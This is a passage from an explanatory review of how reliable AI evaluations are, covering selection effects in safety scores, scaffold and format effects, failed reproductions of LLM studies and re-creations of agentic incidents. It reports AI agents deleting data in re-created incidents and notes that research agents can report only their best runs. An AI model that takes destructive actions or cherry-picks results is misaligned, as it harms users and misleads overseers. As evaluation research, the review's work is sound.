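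These benchmarks measure ability, so companies want high scores. A developer hoping for a finding of no danger wants a low score, so selection would bias its reported result downward instead of upward. Suppose that ten versions of a model can each complete 50% of all tasks of a dangerous kind, and that the developer tests each version on its own random set of 100 tasks. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 42% on average, so a developer that released that version and reported its score would understate the danger by about eight points. The gap would be smaller if all ten versions faced the same 100 tasks, because an unusually easy or hard set would tend to raise or lower all the scores together.

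A developer may reasonably choose the version that looks safest, since it may really be safer. Retesting that version on new tasks would show how much of its low score was luck. Arena retests models automatically because people keep voting after a release, but a developer's safety testing usually ends when the system card is published. Neither study shows that any developer has chosen a safety score in this way.

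### How test conditions change measured safety

Developers can also get a more favourable result by changing how they run or score a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much such choices affect results in a preregistered study of six leading models, with 60,112 scored answers. Its four tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that can call a model several times and check or combine its answers.

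Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts and handles each in a separate call, lowered it by an average of 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Part of the overall drop probably comes from the test rather than the models. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, the separate calls rarely included the answer options. Gringras put the options back for five of the models on the bias and truthfulness tests. Four recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

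The format of the questions affected the results even without this scaffold. In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

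A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect the scoring method as well as the wording. The choice of format also changes which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on the multiple-choice questions, with 57% against 42% for Opus 4.6. On the open-ended ones, Opus led with 75% against 60%.

The scoring method can matter just as much. Gringras used an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused a request. A simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A programming error also produced a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall. Gringras caught the error by reading the answers alongside their scores.

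The study's plan listed 29 analysis choices, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. Varying three of them gave 18 versions of the main analysis, and varying nine gave 384 versions of an exploratory one. The harmful effect of the third scaffold was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. Results were much less stable for the scaffold in which a second call criticises the first answer. The main analysis found a small drop in safety, but 74% of the exploratory versions found a significant improvement. The exploratory versions left out one of the six models, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, an analyst who wanted to recommend this scaffold could have chosen from many versions that favoured it.

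Preregistration let readers see what had changed in the study, though it didn't prevent mistakes. The original sycophancy questions turned out not to measure sycophancy, so Gringras replaced them and kept the old ones as a comparison. Gringras also added a sixth model and changed the main statistical method. Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the results reduces the third scaffold's effect from 7.3 points to 5.6.

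The study doesn't show that developers choose test conditions to get good results, and it didn't cover dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons knowledge. But the format effects of 5 to 20 points are larger than any winner's curse that Xu and colleagues found, and adding more questions would not shrink them. Another team using the same format would get the same reassuring score, so replication would not reveal these effects.

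### Attempts to reproduce AI studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat studies that used language models for software tasks. They started with 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

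The team repeated the experiments in each of the five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. No study passed on every figure, but two passed on most and three failed.

The largest gap was in a study of translating computer programs from one language to another. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the repeats gave between 46% and 55%. It did not name the exact version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. In other studies, some repeats did better than the original. If authors had simply published their luckiest runs, most repeats should have done worse.

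Most of the 18 studies had practical problems, and many had several. Six had missing files, six had conflicts between software versions, five had faulty code and five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn. Some of the papers carried a conference badge certifying that others could reuse their materials, but a year later half of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce results from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They chose one central result from each paper in advance. Four agents each tried every paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The table shows how the best agent did, depending on what the authors had released.

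| Released by the authors | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Missing materials made the task harder, but they can't explain why every agent failed on most of the papers that came with all their materials. The agents often gave up early, and failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the available computing time. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. In an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. That project used different papers and its own criteria, but the gap suggests that many of the results the agents failed to reproduce were reproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI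 or Google, which would probably do better.

More AI research now comes from agents like these, and their results can be hard to check for the same reasons. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An agent can also easily run an experiment hundreds of times and report the best result, so it can select among attempts more easily than a human researcher can.

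### Re-creating reported incidents

Attempts to repeat findings have been more successful with reports of AI agents causing real-world harm, such as deleting a company's data. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 such reports and built 108 offline re-creations of 96 incidents. Each re-creation had a control version without the feature reported to have caused the harm. The team then ran agents based on five current models in both versions.

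The reported harm occurred in 89% of the re-creations. The five models caused it in 18% to 33% of individual runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. This difference is strong evidence that the reported causes were usually real.

The 89% should not be read as a replication rate, because a re-creation counted as a success if the harm occurred in any of its runs. If the chance of harm were 20% in each run, 15 runs would produce it at least once 96% of the time, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a significant result. Wang and colleagues also diagnosed re-creations that failed, fixed them and ran them again. This is a sensible way to build a working test, and the controls guard against re-creations that cause harm for some other reason. But if any of the repairs worked, the success rate on the first attempt was below 89%.

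The incidents were also not a random sample. They were harmful or newsworthy enough for someone to report, and the team preferred those with detailed sources. Most of the re-creations used newer models than the original incidents did. They show that current models can still make a reported mistake, not whether a published safety test would give the same result again.

### Separating selection from other causes

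A failed repetition is weak evidence of selection until other explanations are ruled out. The table lists the signs of each possible cause and where there is evidence of it.

| Cause of failure | What it would look like | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a lucky result | New runs on the same model are usually less favourable than the published one | Leaderboard scores, but no direct evidence from safety tests |
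| Missing code or data | Nobody can run the original experiment | Many of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried |
| A changed or withdrawn model | Results move in either direction, or the test can't be run | Five of the 18 studies relied on withdrawn models |
| Limits of whoever repeats the study | Someone else succeeds with the same materials | Probably many of the failures in RECLAIM |

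The program translation study may have had a lucky run, OpenAI may have changed the model, or both may have happened. Finding out would require rerunning the study on the original version of GPT-4, and nobody knows exactly which version that was. OpenAI promises not to change the behaviour of a model version once it has a fixed name, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice.

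Selection is easiest to detect when the model is unchanged, the materials are complete and the repeat uses new test items. The identical copies on Chatbot Arena and the split benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used to check their correction came close to these conditions, but both concerned general ability. A similar test for safety would rerun the tests behind published scores for models with public weights, using new items, and check whether the new scores are consistently less favourable.

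### Why safety evaluations have no replication rate yet

Independent checks of safety research seem to be rare. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited one, though the pilot may have missed some checks because a paper can't cite a replication published after it. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, so their authors were open about their doubts. Navaie classified all ten papers alone, and a larger study with a second reader is under way.

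None of the AI studies repeated a defined set of published safety evaluations the way the large projects in psychology and economics repeated published experiments. Gringras varied the test conditions instead of repeating published findings. Angermeir and colleagues looked at software engineering and could run only five studies. The papers in RECLAIM come from machine learning in general, and its success rate depends heavily on the agents. Wang and colleagues re-created incidents rather than evaluations. An average of the success rates from these studies would have no clear meaning.

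Choosing the original findings is also hard because the standard definition counts only findings of danger, and no complete list of these exists. Many of them concern models that developers never released or have since withdrawn, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Others are based on both tests and expert judgment, so they have no single score to compare.

A project would also need to repeat about 100 findings to estimate the replication rate to within ten percentage points, if the true rate were around 50%. Angermeir and colleagues could test five findings. Even if all five had replicated, the true rate could still be about 50%.
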